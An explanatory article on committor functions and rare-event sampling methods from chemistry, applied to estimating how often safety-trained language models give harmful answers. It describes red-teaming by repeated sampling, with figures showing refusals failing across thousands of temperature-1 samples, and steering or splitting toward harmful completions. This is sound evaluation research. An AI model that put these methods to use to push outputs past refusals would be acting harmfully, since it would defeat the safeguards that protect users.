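# Committor-guided search for rare failures in language models, and how far the analogy with molecular reactions holds

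## Rare failures and the committor

The committor is the probability that a random process, starting from its current state, will reach a particular one of two end states before the other. Chemists and physicists use it to study events that their computer simulations almost never produce, such as the folding of a protein. By 2026 several research groups had applied methods from that field to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In this setting, the two end states are a harmful answer and a harmless one, and the committor of a half-written answer is the probability that it turns out harmful if the model continues as usual.

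Harmful answers have become uncommon, which makes them hard to study. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that freshly trained models often produce undesirable text, and that later training makes this text very unlikely but not impossible. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million would occur about 2,500 times a day. This would be true only if every message were equally risky, and a request for help with fraud is riskier than a request for a soup recipe. Researchers therefore usually fix one prompt and estimate how often the model fails on it.

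### How a model writes an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, often a hundred thousand or more. The prompt is the text the user supplies, and the prefix is the prompt plus the answer so far. At each step, the model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the prefix. This repeats until the software draws a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

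The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prefix before it:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A language model with a fixed prompt is a random process in the mathematical sense, and Dorman and colleagues treat it as one. If the state is the entire prefix, it is also a Markov process, meaning that the next step depends only on the present state.

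A setting called the sampling temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token i a score s(i), and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(s(i)/T). At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens more heavily, and in the limit of zero the software always takes the most likely one. This is called greedy decoding, and in principle it gives the same answer every time. Any other temperature gives a range of answers, so a failure rate means little unless the temperature is also stated.

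Researchers also need a way to decide which finished answers count as failures. People can't read millions of answers, so researchers use a judge, which is a classifier or another language model that reads each answer and returns a verdict or a score. Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which a model fails. Most of that effort focuses on the inputs. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that the usual tests vary the prompts widely but draw only one or a few answers to each. Such tests can miss a failure that appears in only some of the answers to a prompt.

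### The cost of counting failures

The obvious way to measure a failure probability p is direct sampling: draw n independent answers from the unmodified model, let the judge mark them, and divide the number of failures by n. The estimate is right on average. Its precision is the trouble. The number of failures follows a binomial distribution with mean np and variance np(1 − p), so the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p itself, is

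relative error = √((1 − p) / (np)).

For small p, the relative error is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures. Reducing it to 10% takes about a hundred failures, whatever p is. If p is one in a million, a hundred failures take about 10^8 answers for one prompt and one model. Halving the error would take four times as many. Liu and colleagues accept a larger error when they put the number of samples needed for an event with probability 10^-5 at around 10^6. That many samples yield about ten failures and a relative error of about 32%, which is enough to estimate little more than the order of magnitude of p.

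A smaller sample usually contains no failures. At 95% confidence, zero failures in n answers rule out only failure probabilities above roughly 3/n, so 10,000 clean answers are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 3 in 10,000. The shortage also makes it harder to learn from failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that an event of probability μ turns up about once in every 1/μ ordinary rollouts, where a rollout is one complete continuation from a given starting text. A classifier meant to recognise partial answers that are more likely to end in failure therefore has almost no positive examples to train on.

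Angell and colleagues show how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any of the tricks attackers use to get round refusals. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and then 10,000 random answers at temperature 1.0. A model that StrongREJECT's creators had trained as a judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

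| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the number of requests that led to a harmful response rose from 5 to about 232. The ranking of models can also change. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the greedy test, but after 10,000 samples Llama has failed on noticeably more requests.

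The two columns of percentages differ in the decoding method as well as in the number of answers, so the greedy figure is not quite what one random answer would give. The right-hand column, "at least one in 10,000", counts a request on which the model fails every tenth time the same as one on which it failed once by chance. A request with a true failure probability of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of being counted in that column.

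Judge errors also matter at this scale. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark about 63% of the requests as having a harmful answer even if there were no real failures. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B limits how much of the results such errors can explain, because even if all its flagged answers were false alarms, the judge's error rate on that model would be only about 1 in 50,000. Error rates may, however, differ between models that word their refusals differently.

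The experiment took more than three million answers per model but still could not resolve probabilities much below 10^-4. Angell and colleagues used it mainly as a benchmark for a method that needs fewer answers, which samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrects for the change.

### Rare crossings between long-lived states

Chemists who simulate molecules ran into the same difficulty decades earlier. In a molecular dynamics simulation, a computer calculates the forces on every atom, moves each atom slightly, and repeats. A simulated protein spends nearly all its time fluctuating within one of a few long-lived arrangements. Call two of them A and B, for example the unfolded and folded forms, or the starting materials and products of a reaction. The energy barrier between them is far higher than the energy that thermal motion normally supplies. Li, Lin and Ren (2019),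 in *Computing Committor Functions for the Study of Rare Events Using Deep Learning*, describe the resulting behaviour as long waiting periods around the stable states and sudden jumps between them.

Simulations seldom last long enough to catch a jump. *Reaction Coordinates are Optimal Channels of Energy Flow* (Ma and Li, 2024) reports that simulations easily cover a few hundred nanoseconds, while the functionally important changes in proteins take milliseconds to hours. A run of 300 nanoseconds is about one three-thousandth of a millisecond. Nearly all of the computing simulates the molecule staying in A, much as nearly all of the 10^8 answers in the calculation above are refusals.

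The committor q(x) is the probability that a trajectory starting from atomic configuration x reaches B before A. It is 0 inside A and 1 inside B. Chemists call the configurations where q(x) = 0.5 the transition state. The molecule is equally likely to reach A or B first from these configurations. Defining the committor requires only the dynamics and definitions of A and B, not a theory of how the reaction works.

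Ma and Li describe the standard procedure for measuring the committor at x, which is to start 50 to 100 trajectories from x, each with different random velocities, and take the fraction that arrives in B. With 100 trajectories and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. If the true value is 0.001, all 100 will most likely return to A, giving an estimate of zero. Direct sampling therefore needs few trajectories near the transition state but impractically many near A.

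Ma and Li trace the idea to Lars Onsager's 1938 work on ion recombination, which centred on the chance that two separated ions meet again instead of escaping from each other. In 1978 van Kampen generalised it, under the name splitting probability, to Markov processes with two stable states. Pratt and Ryter later used it to define the transition state. In the late 1990s Du and colleagues, and David Chandler's group, made it the criterion for judging any proposed description of a reaction's progress.

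For a process that moves in discrete steps between separate states, the committor obeys a simple equation. Helfmann, Ribera Borrell and colleagues (2020), in *Extending Transition Path Theory*, give it in this form, with P(x,y) for the probability of stepping from x to y:

q(x) = Σ_y P(x,y) q(y) for x outside A and B,
with q equal to 0 throughout A and to 1 throughout B.

The first line follows from the Markov property. From x, the process moves to y with probability P(x,y), and its chance of reaching B first is then q(y), regardless of how it got there. So q(x) is the average of q(y) over the possible next states, weighted by P(x,y). For text, x is a prefix, the next states are its one-token extensions, and the weights are the model's token probabilities.

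There is one such equation for every state, and together they form a linear system that a computer can solve if there are few enough states. Strand, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights*, solved such a system directly for a model of two genes that suppress each other, with several million states. Molecules are harder because N atoms need 3N coordinates, and Li and colleagues consider conventional grid methods infeasible even for two or three atoms. Text has a similar problem, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different answers of 100 tokens. In both fields, researchers therefore have to estimate the committor from samples or approximate it with a learned function.

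### A walk of ten steps

A random walk on the numbers 0 to 10 shows how the committor behaves. At each move, the walker goes up by one with probability 1/3 and down by one with probability 2/3. Let A be the number 0 and B the number 10. This is the gambler's ruin problem, which Christiaan Huygens published in 1657. A gambler playing a losing game tries to reach a fixed sum before going broke.

The equation for the numbers in between is

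q(k) = (1/3) q(k+1) + (2/3) q(k−1).

Rearranged, it reads q(k+1) − q(k) = 2 [q(k) − q(k−1)]. Each step up is worth twice as much as the step before it. If the first step, from 0 to 1, adds an amount d, the next adds 2d, then 4d, and the tenth adds 512d. The ten amounts sum to 1023d and must come to 1, so d = 1/1023 and

q(k) = (2^k − 1) / 1023.

The walker reaches 10 before 0 with probability 1/1023, or about 0.1%, if it starts from 1. The probability is 31/1023 (about 3%) from 5, which is halfway along, and 255/1023 (just under 25%) from 8. It is 511/1023, just under one half, from 9, so the odds become roughly even only one step from the target.

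Distance along the line is thus a poor measure of progress. A walker at 5 has covered half the distance but will still fail 97 times in 100. The last step, from 9 to 10, raises the probability of success from about one half to 1. These differences come entirely from the downward bias in the dynamics, which the equal spacing of the points does not show. Likewise, a partial answer may look halfway to a harmful one and still have a very small chance of becoming one.

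In the same example, direct sampling takes about 102,000 walks from 1 to estimate q(1) to within 10%, but about 100 walks from 9 to estimate q(9) as closely.

### Reactive trajectories and transition path theory

The committor describes what is likely to happen from a single state onward. A full account of a rare event should also describe the route the system takes from A to B. *Towards a Theory of Transition Paths* (E and Vanden-Eijnden, 2006) set out transition path theory to do this for processes that keep moving between A and B indefinitely. The older transition state theory predicts how often a system crosses a chosen dividing surface, but its predictions depend heavily on the choice of surface, and it gives little information about the rest of the route.

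The basic object is the reactive trajectory, which Earle and Van Koten (2025) define in *Relative Entropy Methods for the Approximation of Reactive Trajectories* as the stretch of a path from the last time it leaves A to the first time it then enters B. This definition excludes excursions that leave A and return to it. The exclusion matters because many failed attempts may pass through a region between A and B that few successful ones cross.

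To tell the two apart, the theory needs a second probability, the backward committor q⁻(x): the chance that a process now at x last came from A and not from B. It is the committor of the same process run in reverse. For processes that look statistically the same in both directions of time, as the simplest models of molecular motion do, q⁻ is just 1 − q. The probability of finding the process at x in the middle of a crossing from A to B is then the product of three factors:

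π(x) q⁻(x) q(x),

where π(x) is the share of all time that the process spends at x. E and Vanden-Eijnden worked this out for a particle in a landscape with two valleys and a pass between them. Outside A and B, the particle is mostly to be found low on the valley slopes. During crossings it is mostly to be found around the pass, which is therefore the bottleneck of the reaction.

The reactive flux between two neighbouring states x and y is the probability, per unit of time, that the process steps from x to y while on a reactive trajectory, which is π(x) q⁻(x) P(x,y) q(y). Subtracting the flux from y to x cancels back-and-forth movement and leaves the net flux, which shows the main channels. The total net flux out of A is the average number of crossings per unit of time.

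To use the ten-step walk as an example, we let it run forever. Suppose that at 0 the walker moves up with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays put, and that at 10 it moves down with probability 2/3 and otherwise stays put. It spends about half of its time at 0 and less than a two-thousandth at 10. The net flux across every interval is 1024/6,282,243 per move, or one crossing in about 6,135 moves. A crossing, measured from the last departure from 0 to the arrival at 10, lasts about 22 moves on average. Crossings are therefore quick, but they are rare because few attempts succeed. The landscape is a steady slope with no mountain pass, and a walker in mid-crossing may be almost anywhere. It is at 5 about 13% of the time, and at 1 and 9 about 7% each.

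E and Vanden-Eijnden assumed a process in equilibrium with unlimited time. Helfmann and colleagues later removed both assumptions. In their version the committor depends on the time n as well as on the state,

q(x, n) = Σ_y P_n(x,y) q(y, n+1),

with the same values as before on A and B, and with the value 0 for every state outside B when time runs out. The deadline can change the route and not only the odds. In one of their examples a particle has two ways from A to B, a direct one over a high barrier and a roundabout one over lower barriers with a shallow valley between them. Given unlimited time, most crossings take the roundabout way, since it does not matter how long the particle sits in the valley. In a short window most of those that succeed go over the high barrier. An answer with a length limit has a deadline of this kind: a prefix that could turn harmful only after the last permitted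 token has a committor of zero.

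## Why the committor is the ideal guide

Transition path theory describes the crossings from A to B, but researchers still need crossings to study. Two families of methods produce them far more often than plain simulation. Importance sampling changes the probabilities of the moves to steer the process toward B, then corrects each result for the change. Splitting keeps the original probabilities, but copies the trajectories that have made progress toward B and drops the ones that have fallen behind. *On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) points out that the committor is the best possible guide for both.

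### The conditioned process

Take all the trajectories that start at x and go on to reach B before A. By Bayes' rule, the share of them whose next state is y is

P*(x,y) = P(x,y) q(y) / q(x).

The numerator is the probability of stepping to y and then succeeding, and the denominator is the probability of succeeding from x. These probabilities define the conditioned process, which is the original process given that it will reach B. Mathematicians call the change from P to P* a Doob transform. The new probabilities sum to 1 because, by the committor equation, the sum of P(x,y) q(y) over all y equals q(x). The conditioned process never enters A, because q is zero there.

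In the ten-step walk, q(5) is 31/1023 and q(6) is 63/1023, so the probability of moving up from 5 rises from 1/3 to (1/3) × (63/31) = 21/31, or about 68%. From 1 it rises to exactly 1, since a step down would end the attempt. Further up it approaches 2/3. Walkers that succeed against a downward drift therefore move almost as if the drift pointed upward with the same strength, and they still step down about a third of the time.

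Importance sampling draws trajectories from a changed process, called the proposal, with step probabilities R(x,y). Each trajectory that reaches B gets a weight equal to the product of P/R over its steps, and every other trajectory gets zero. The average of these weights estimates the probability of reaching B under the original process. This estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every path to B that the original process can, because a path that the proposal produces twice as often counts half as much.

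With the conditioned process as the proposal, each step contributes P/P* = q(x)/q(y), and the product along a path x₀, x₁, …, xₙ collapses:

weight = [q(x₀)/q(x₁)] × [q(x₁)/q(x₂)] × … × [q(xₙ₋₁)/q(xₙ)] = q(x₀)/q(xₙ) = q(x₀).

The intermediate terms cancel, and q(xₙ) is 1 because the path ends in B. Every trajectory succeeds and has the same weight, so the estimate has zero variance and a single trajectory gives the exact answer. For example, the straight climb from 1 to 10 has probability 1/19,683 in the original walk and 1023/19,683 in the conditioned one, a ratio of 1/1023. A detour of one extra step down and one extra step up multiplies both probabilities by 2/9, so the ratio stays the same.

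The formula for P* contains q(x₀), the number the researcher wants to know, but a rough approximation to P* can do nearly as well. Suppose the researcher swaps the walk's probabilities, so that it moves up with probability 2/3 everywhere. Just over half of the walks from 1 then reach 10, and each of those has weight 1/512. About 100 walks give an estimate with a 10% error, while direct sampling needs 102,000.

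A stronger upward push makes the estimate worse. If the proposal moves up with probability 0.9, 89% of walks from 1 succeed, but the straight climb has a weight of 0.00013, compared with a true probability of 0.00098. Each extra step down and back up multiplies the weight by about 2.5. About 91% of walks give estimates below the true value, and they contribute only a quarter of the average. The rest comes from long paths that this proposal almost never produces. Their weights grow so fast with length that the variance is infinite.

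*Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) warns more generally that importance sampling with a badly chosen proposal can be much worse than direct sampling, and that the instability may stay hidden until the researcher has generated an enormous number of samples.

### Splitting

Splitting dates from 1951, when Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described it for simulations of particle transmission. When a particle entered a more important region, they replaced it with two copies of half the weight and continued each independently. According to *Multilevel Splitting for Estimating Rare Event Probabilities* (Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues, 1999), Bayes published a version in 1970 under the confusing name "importance sampling". In 1991 Villén-Altamirano and Villén-Altamirano revived the idea as RESTART, which engineers used to estimate how often computer and communication systems fail.

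These versions place a series of levels between the start and the target. The target probability is the probability of reaching the first level, times the probability of reaching the second from there, and so on. Each factor is large enough to measure. For instance, six factors of 1/10 give a target probability of one in a million.

If a trajectory gets from one level to the next with probability r, and the program makes R copies at each level, the population of trajectories changes by a factor of about Rr per level. The population tends to die out before the target if Rr is below 1 and grows exponentially if Rr is above 1. Glasserman and colleagues proved that, in the class of models they studied, the best choice is R = 1/r, which keeps the population steady. In one of their queueing examples, 500 seconds of computing was enough for 490,000 repetitions with five copies per split but only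 1,150 with eight.

The researcher also has to know the system well enough to place the levels. Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, addressed this with a version that sets the levels during the run. In its most common form, adaptive multilevel splitting works as follows:

1. Run N trajectories from the start, each until it reaches A or B.
2. Rank them by the highest value that the progress score took anywhere along each one. The progress score is any function that rates how close a state is to B.
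3. Drop the trajectory with the lowest value, z.
4. Pick a survivor at random, copy it up to the moment it first rose above z, and simulate a fresh continuation from there until it reaches A or B.
5. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by 1 − 1/N. Return to step 2 until all N trajectories have reached B.

After J rounds, the estimate is (1 − 1/N)^J. If ℓ trajectories tie for last place, the program drops all of them, and the factor for that round becomes 1 − ℓ/N. If all N trajectories tie without reaching B, the run ends with an estimate of zero.

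Ties are the rule in the ten-step walk if position is the score. About two thirds of the walks from 1 step straight down to 0 and never get above 1. The program drops them and restarts copies of the survivors from 2. From 2, a walk reaches 3 before 0 with probability 3/7, from 3 it reaches 4 with probability 7/15, and so on up to 511/1023 for the last step. The nine survival fractions multiply to

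(1/3) × (3/7) × (7/15) × … × (511/1023) = 1/1023.

Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, much as the weights of the conditioned process did.

Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, worked out the precision for processes with continuous paths and large N. With the committor as the score, the variance of the estimate, as a fraction of p², is

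relative variance = |ln p| / N,

and no other score does better. The reason is easiest to see in the ideal case, where every restart is independent of the other trajectories. Each round then lowers the logarithm of the estimate by about 1/N, so the program needs about N|ln p| rounds. The actual number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Dividing √(N|ln p|) by N gives a relative error of √(|ln p|/N).

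For p = 10^-6, |ln p| is 13.8. Estimating p with an error of 10% then takes about 1,400 trajectories and 19,000 partial restarts, or about 20,000 simulations in total. Direct sampling needs 10^8 runs for the same error.

Comparing methods by number of runs makes splitting look somewhat better than it is, because most direct runs fall back into A almost at once, while restarts begin further along and last longer. The ten-step walk is small enough to count individual moves, so the table gives the number of moves needed to estimate q(1) to within 10%. A single conditioned walk gives q(1) exactly.

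| Method | Walks | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 102,000 | 304,000 |
| Adaptive splitting, position as score | 1,060, plus 5,100 restarts | 60,000 |
| Importance sampling, swapped probabilities | 100 | 1,200 |
| Importance sampling, exact committor | 1 | 21 |

Splitting reduces the number of moves by a factor of about five, although it reduces the number of walks by a factor of seventeen. The advantage grows quickly for rarer events, because the number of moves splitting needs depends on the logarithm of p. Importance sampling looks far better here only because a good proposal is easy to guess for such a simple walk.

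Adaptive splitting also works with a less accurate guide than importance sampling does. Importance sampling needs the ratios q(y)/q(x) at every step, and errors in them multiply along the path. Adaptive splitting uses the score only to rank trajectories and to find where to restart them, so any score that puts the states in the same order as the committor works equally well. In the ten-step walk, position gives the right order, although it is a very poor estimate of the chance of success. Cérou and colleagues make the same point about one-dimensional processes in general. With more dimensions, states at the same distance from the target can have very different chances of reaching it, so the choice of score begins to matter.

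### What a poor score costs

Garvels, van Ommeren and Kroese (2002), in *On the importance function in splitting simulation*, identified where the damage comes from. Suppose m trajectories arrive at a level in various states, and the program starts R copies from each. Let r(X) be the probability of reaching the next level from arrival state X, and r̄ its average. The estimate of r̄ then has variance

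[r̄(1 − r̄) + (R − 1) Var r(X)] / (mR).

The first term is sampling noise. The second depends on how much the chance of success varies among the arrival states. Copying makes it worse, because all R copies of a state with almost no chance of success start with that same low chance. The second term vanishes if every state on the level has the same chance of success, which means the level is a surface of constant committor.

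Garvels and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with a process that can reach an intermediate level in either of two regions. Many trajectories reach it in region C, where they have almost no chance of going on to the target. The few that reach it in region D have a much better chance. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the process reaches the level in C with probability 1 in 100 and goes on to the target from there with probability 1 in a million. Suppose also that it reaches the level in D with probability 1 in 100,000 and goes on to the target from there with probability 1 in 10. The true probability of reaching the target is then just over 10^-6, and nearly all of it comes from trajectories through D.

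A run with 100 trajectories at the intermediate level has a 90% chance of containing none in D, in which case its estimate will be about 10^-8, a hundred times too low. When one trajectory does land in D, the estimate is about 10^-5, ten times too high. The average over many runs is right, but a researcher who made ten runs would have a 37% chance of seeing only low results, all in close agreement. The committor would avoid this problem by ranking the states in D far above those in C.

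The estimator is therefore mathematically unbiased even with a bad score. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) proves this for a wide class of adaptive methods and tests several scores on a system with an upper and a lower channel. With a good score, about half of the runs used only the upper channel and half only the lower, and both groups gave similar estimates. With a bad score, very few runs went through the upper channel, but their estimates were so much larger that they contributed a great deal to the average. An average over a small number of runs can easily miss them, so it tends to be too low, which specialists call "apparent bias".

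Glasserman and the same colleagues drew a general condition from such cases in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* (1998): the levels must fit the most likely path to the target. They also found that well-chosen levels are often not enough to make the method as efficient as theory allows. The condition is hardest to meet when the target consists of several separate regions. Wadman, Crommelin and Frank explain in *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets* (2014) that the most likely path to an intermediate level may then be quite different from the most likely path to the target. They propose estimating the probability of each region separately.

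Cérou and colleagues showed that, for large N, the variance of adaptive splitting is at most twice that of direct sampling with the same number of trajectories, whatever the score. Importance sampling has no such bound, as the walk with the 0.9 push showed. But the bound helps little when the event is rare, because at p = 10^-6 it allows a variance about 145,000 times the ideal one.

Scores in real use tend to fall between these extremes. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (Lucente, Rolland and colleagues, 2021) compares three scores on a particle in a two-dimensional landscape with three wells, where the particle can cross directly over the highest barrier or go around through the third well. The standard deviation was 1.4 times the ideal when the score was horizontal position, 1.25 times when it was a measure of distance from the start, and 1.12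 times when it was a committor learned from a long simulation containing 21 crossings. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of trajectories, a factor of 1.4 means the method needs about twice as many trajectories as with the exact committor.

The hand-made scores also biased the results. Scoring by horizontal position gave too much weight to crossings through the direct channel, and even averaged over thousands of runs, the estimated probability was detectably below the value from direct simulation. Lucente and colleagues could detect no such error with the learned committor once they used at least 250 trajectories. But when the committor was learned from data with only two crossings, the standard deviation was about 1.6 times the ideal, worse than with either hand-made score.

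### Learning the committor by steering

The problem is circular, because an efficient search needs the committor, which is what the search is meant to find. Cérou and colleagues note that computing the committor exactly is usually much harder than estimating the one probability of interest. Lucente and colleagues suggest iterating, using a rough committor to guide the sampling and then using the samples to improve the committor for the next round.

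Du, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, give this loop a firmer basis. Stochastic optimal control is the theory of how to steer a randomly moving system at the lowest cost. They start from a process with natural drift b and noise of strength σ, and add a push u:

dX = [b(X) + σu(X)] dt + σ dW,

where dW is the random noise. The cost of a trajectory is half the square of the push, added up over time, plus a penalty for ending in the wrong place. In the simplest version the penalty is zero in B and infinite in A.

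Charging for the square of the push may look arbitrary, but it has a statistical meaning. The average charge equals the relative entropy between the steered trajectories and the natural ones, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The cheapest push therefore gets the system to B with the smallest possible change to its natural behaviour. That is what the conditioned process does, and the solution has a simple form:

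lowest cost from x = −ln q(x),  best push u*(x) = σᵀ ∇ ln q(x).

Here ∇ is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, and σᵀ is the transpose of σ. Differentiating the logarithm of the committor thus gives the best steering force, and the lowest cost gives the committor on a logarithmic scale. For an event of probability p = 10^-6, the cost of forcing it is at least |ln p| ≈ 13.8, and the same |ln p| sets the number of trajectories in ideal splitting. Hartmann and colleagues first put committor estimation in this form in 2013, and *Optimal control formulation of transition path problems for Markov Jump Processes* (2023) extends the link between committor and control to systems that jump between separate states.

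The exact force is hard to simulate because it grows without limit near the edge of A, where q falls to zero. Earle and Van Koten warn that standard numerical methods may fail there. Du and colleagues keep the force finite by learning a rescaled committor that runs from a small number ξ in A to 1 − ξ in B, and a simple formula recovers the true committor afterwards. However, trajectories steered in this way can still fall back into A. Where q is far below ξ, the rescaled force is also only about q/ξ times as strong as the exact one, so it helps little close to A.

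Training can use trajectories that don't complete a crossing. Du and colleagues stop each trajectory after a fixed time if it has reached neither A nor B, and use the current estimate at the stopping point in place of the missing outcome. They prove that only the correct cost function is self-consistent under this rule. Their main method also corrects for the force applied during each simulation, so it can reuse old trajectories after the estimate changes. They tested it on molecules ranging from alanine dipeptide, a standard small test case, to a miniature protein in water with thousands of atoms. It learned the committor significantly faster than a comparable method without steering. *Pharos* (2026) uses a similar loop, with stored trajectories from earlier rounds.

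Simulations guided by an approximate committor produce trajectories with somewhat wrong frequencies. Earle and Van Koten derived weights that correct for this and can be computed without the exact committor. Importance sampling with these weights worked well on a two-dimensional test problem. Earle and Van Koten do not expect it to be reliable when the approximation is poor, because the weights are exponentials of quantities that add up along the path, so a few trajectories can dominate the average.

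The loop can also reinforce mistakes. If the estimate is too low along one route, it will steer trajectories toward other routes, and the next round of data will contain little to correct it. Du and colleagues rule this out in their theory by assuming that training trajectories start from every part of the space between A and B. In practice, their procedure can draw starting points from the places where crossings spend most of their time. This focuses the computing where it is most useful, but finding those places requires an estimate of the committor, so a route missing from the estimate will supply few starting points.

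## Defining the states, the target and the reference for text

The formulas for committors, steering and splitting assume a Markov process and two sets of end states. To apply them to a language model, a researcher has to choose what counts as a state, how much text makes up one step, and which answers belong to the target set (the failures) and the reference set (the harmless outcomes). Changing the target or reference set changes the failure probability, while the choice of state and step mostly affects how hard it is to estimate.

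### Text as a Markov chain

A common objection to applying the theory of Markov processes to language is that language has memory. In *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models*, for example, Sagawa (2026) calls the token sequences of language models "genuinely non-Markovian". This is correct for the two kinds of state Sagawa considers. The first is the latest token alone, but the next token also depends on earlier text: almost any noun can follow "the", and the earlier text determines which nouns are likely. The second is a larger state, a fixed-size summary of the text. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, computes this summary from all the earlier tokens, so the next summary generally cannot be computed from the previous one and the newest token alone.

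If the state is the whole prefix, the process has no memory beyond its current state, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the prefix alone. Sagawa points out that a transformer's cache, which holds intermediate results for every earlier token, can also serve as a state that the network updates step by step, but sets this option aside because the cache grows with the text. The committor equation still applies because it doesn't need states of a fixed size.

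*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole prefix as the chain's state and sets a length limit to keep the number of states finite. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) also treats every possible text string as a state.

A very long text can exceed a model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. In the formulation in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), each new token then pushes the oldest one out of the window. The remaining tokens are enough to predict the next token, but not the verdict of a judge who will read the whole answer. The state for a committor therefore has to contain everything that affects either the model's next token or the judge's verdict.

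With v for a token and xv for the prefix x extended by v, the committor equation becomes

q(x) = Σ_v p(v | x) q(xv),

where q is 1 for a finished answer that counts as a failure and 0 for any other finished answer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* gives the same recursion, but real answers have far too many possible continuations for anyone to solve it in full.

### A small token tree

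The calculation takes a few lines on a small tree. Suppose a user asks for a scam email, and the answer begins with "Sorry" (probability 0.90), "Well" (0.08) or "Sure" (0.02). Each first token has two possible second tokens. A third draw stands for the rest of the answer, which is either harmful or safe. All the numbers are made up.

| Prefix x | Probability of reaching it, p(x) | Committor, q(x) | p(x) q(x) |
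|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" + "." | 0.891 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sorry" + "but" | 0.009 | 0.2 | 0.0018 |
| "Well" + "no" | 0.076 | 0 | 0 |
| "Well" + "yes" | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.0012 |
| "Sure" + "?" | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.0010 |
| "Sure" + "," | 0.010 | 0.6 | 0.0060 |

Working backward, the committor of "Sorry" is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. It is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 for "Well" and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35 for "Sure". The committor of the prompt is then

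q(prompt) = 0.90 × 0.002 + 0.08 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.01,

so one answer in a hundred is a failure.

Gross and colleagues built a tool, LLMChecker, that does this for real models and very short texts. At each prefix it takes the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α or it has k tokens. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state. The tool then passes the tree to a model checker, a program that computes the probability of reaching any specified kind of state. In one test, with α = 0.8 and k = 15, the text began "The player won because" and Mistral-7B generated at most five more tokens. The tree had about 255,000 states and took more than six hours to build and almost seven to check. The probability that the text would at some point lean male was 0.0365.

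This figure is exact for the pruned tree but only a lower bound for the model because, as Nazeri and colleagues note, the harmful branches in any part of the tree cannot add up to more than the true probability. Adding everything in the terminal states gives an upper bound. Kapoor and colleagues, who use the same pruning, show that if every step keeps a share α of the probability, at least α^L survives L steps. For α = 0.8 and five steps, that guarantees only about a third, and less if the limit of k tokens takes effect first.

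Pruning by likelihood is especially risky when failures start with an unlikely token. In the small tree, a threshold of 0.9 would keep only "Sorry" and then the full stop. The search would find no harmful probability and leave 0.109 in the terminal states, so the true value could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.109. Gross and colleagues tested the effect of the limit k on Gemma-2B with two added tokens and α = 0.9. Lowering k from 32,000 to 9 shrank the tree from 9,637 states to 499 and changed the result from 0.005 to 0.004. That loss is tolerable for an event this probable, but the test doesn't establish how pruning would affect the result for an event with a probability of one in a million. Nazeri and colleagues instead use the model's internal activations to choose which branches to explore, favouring those that seem likely to become harmful.

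### How memory comes back

Methods for full-length answers usually replace the prefix with something smaller, such as a progress score. This reintroduces memory, because the future then depends on the past as well as on the current state. Suppose a score treats "Sorry but" and "Well yes" as the same state, a hedged opening. Of all the answers that reach this state, 23% become harmful, but the figure is 20% for those that began with "Sorry" and 30% for those that began with "Well".

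If LLMChecker kept only its measurements of each text, such as a count of gendered words, the model checker would merge different texts that had the same measurements. Gross and colleagues therefore give every state a unique number.

Chemists face the same problem. According to Strand and colleagues, those who study large molecules usually choose one or a few collective variables, such as the distance between two parts of a protein, and estimate a committor for each value. That committor is an average over all the configurations that share the value. Even a complete list of atomic positions leaves out the velocities, and the standard way to measure a committor is to draw them at random and average over them. For both text and molecules, most useful summaries lose the Markov property that the full description has.

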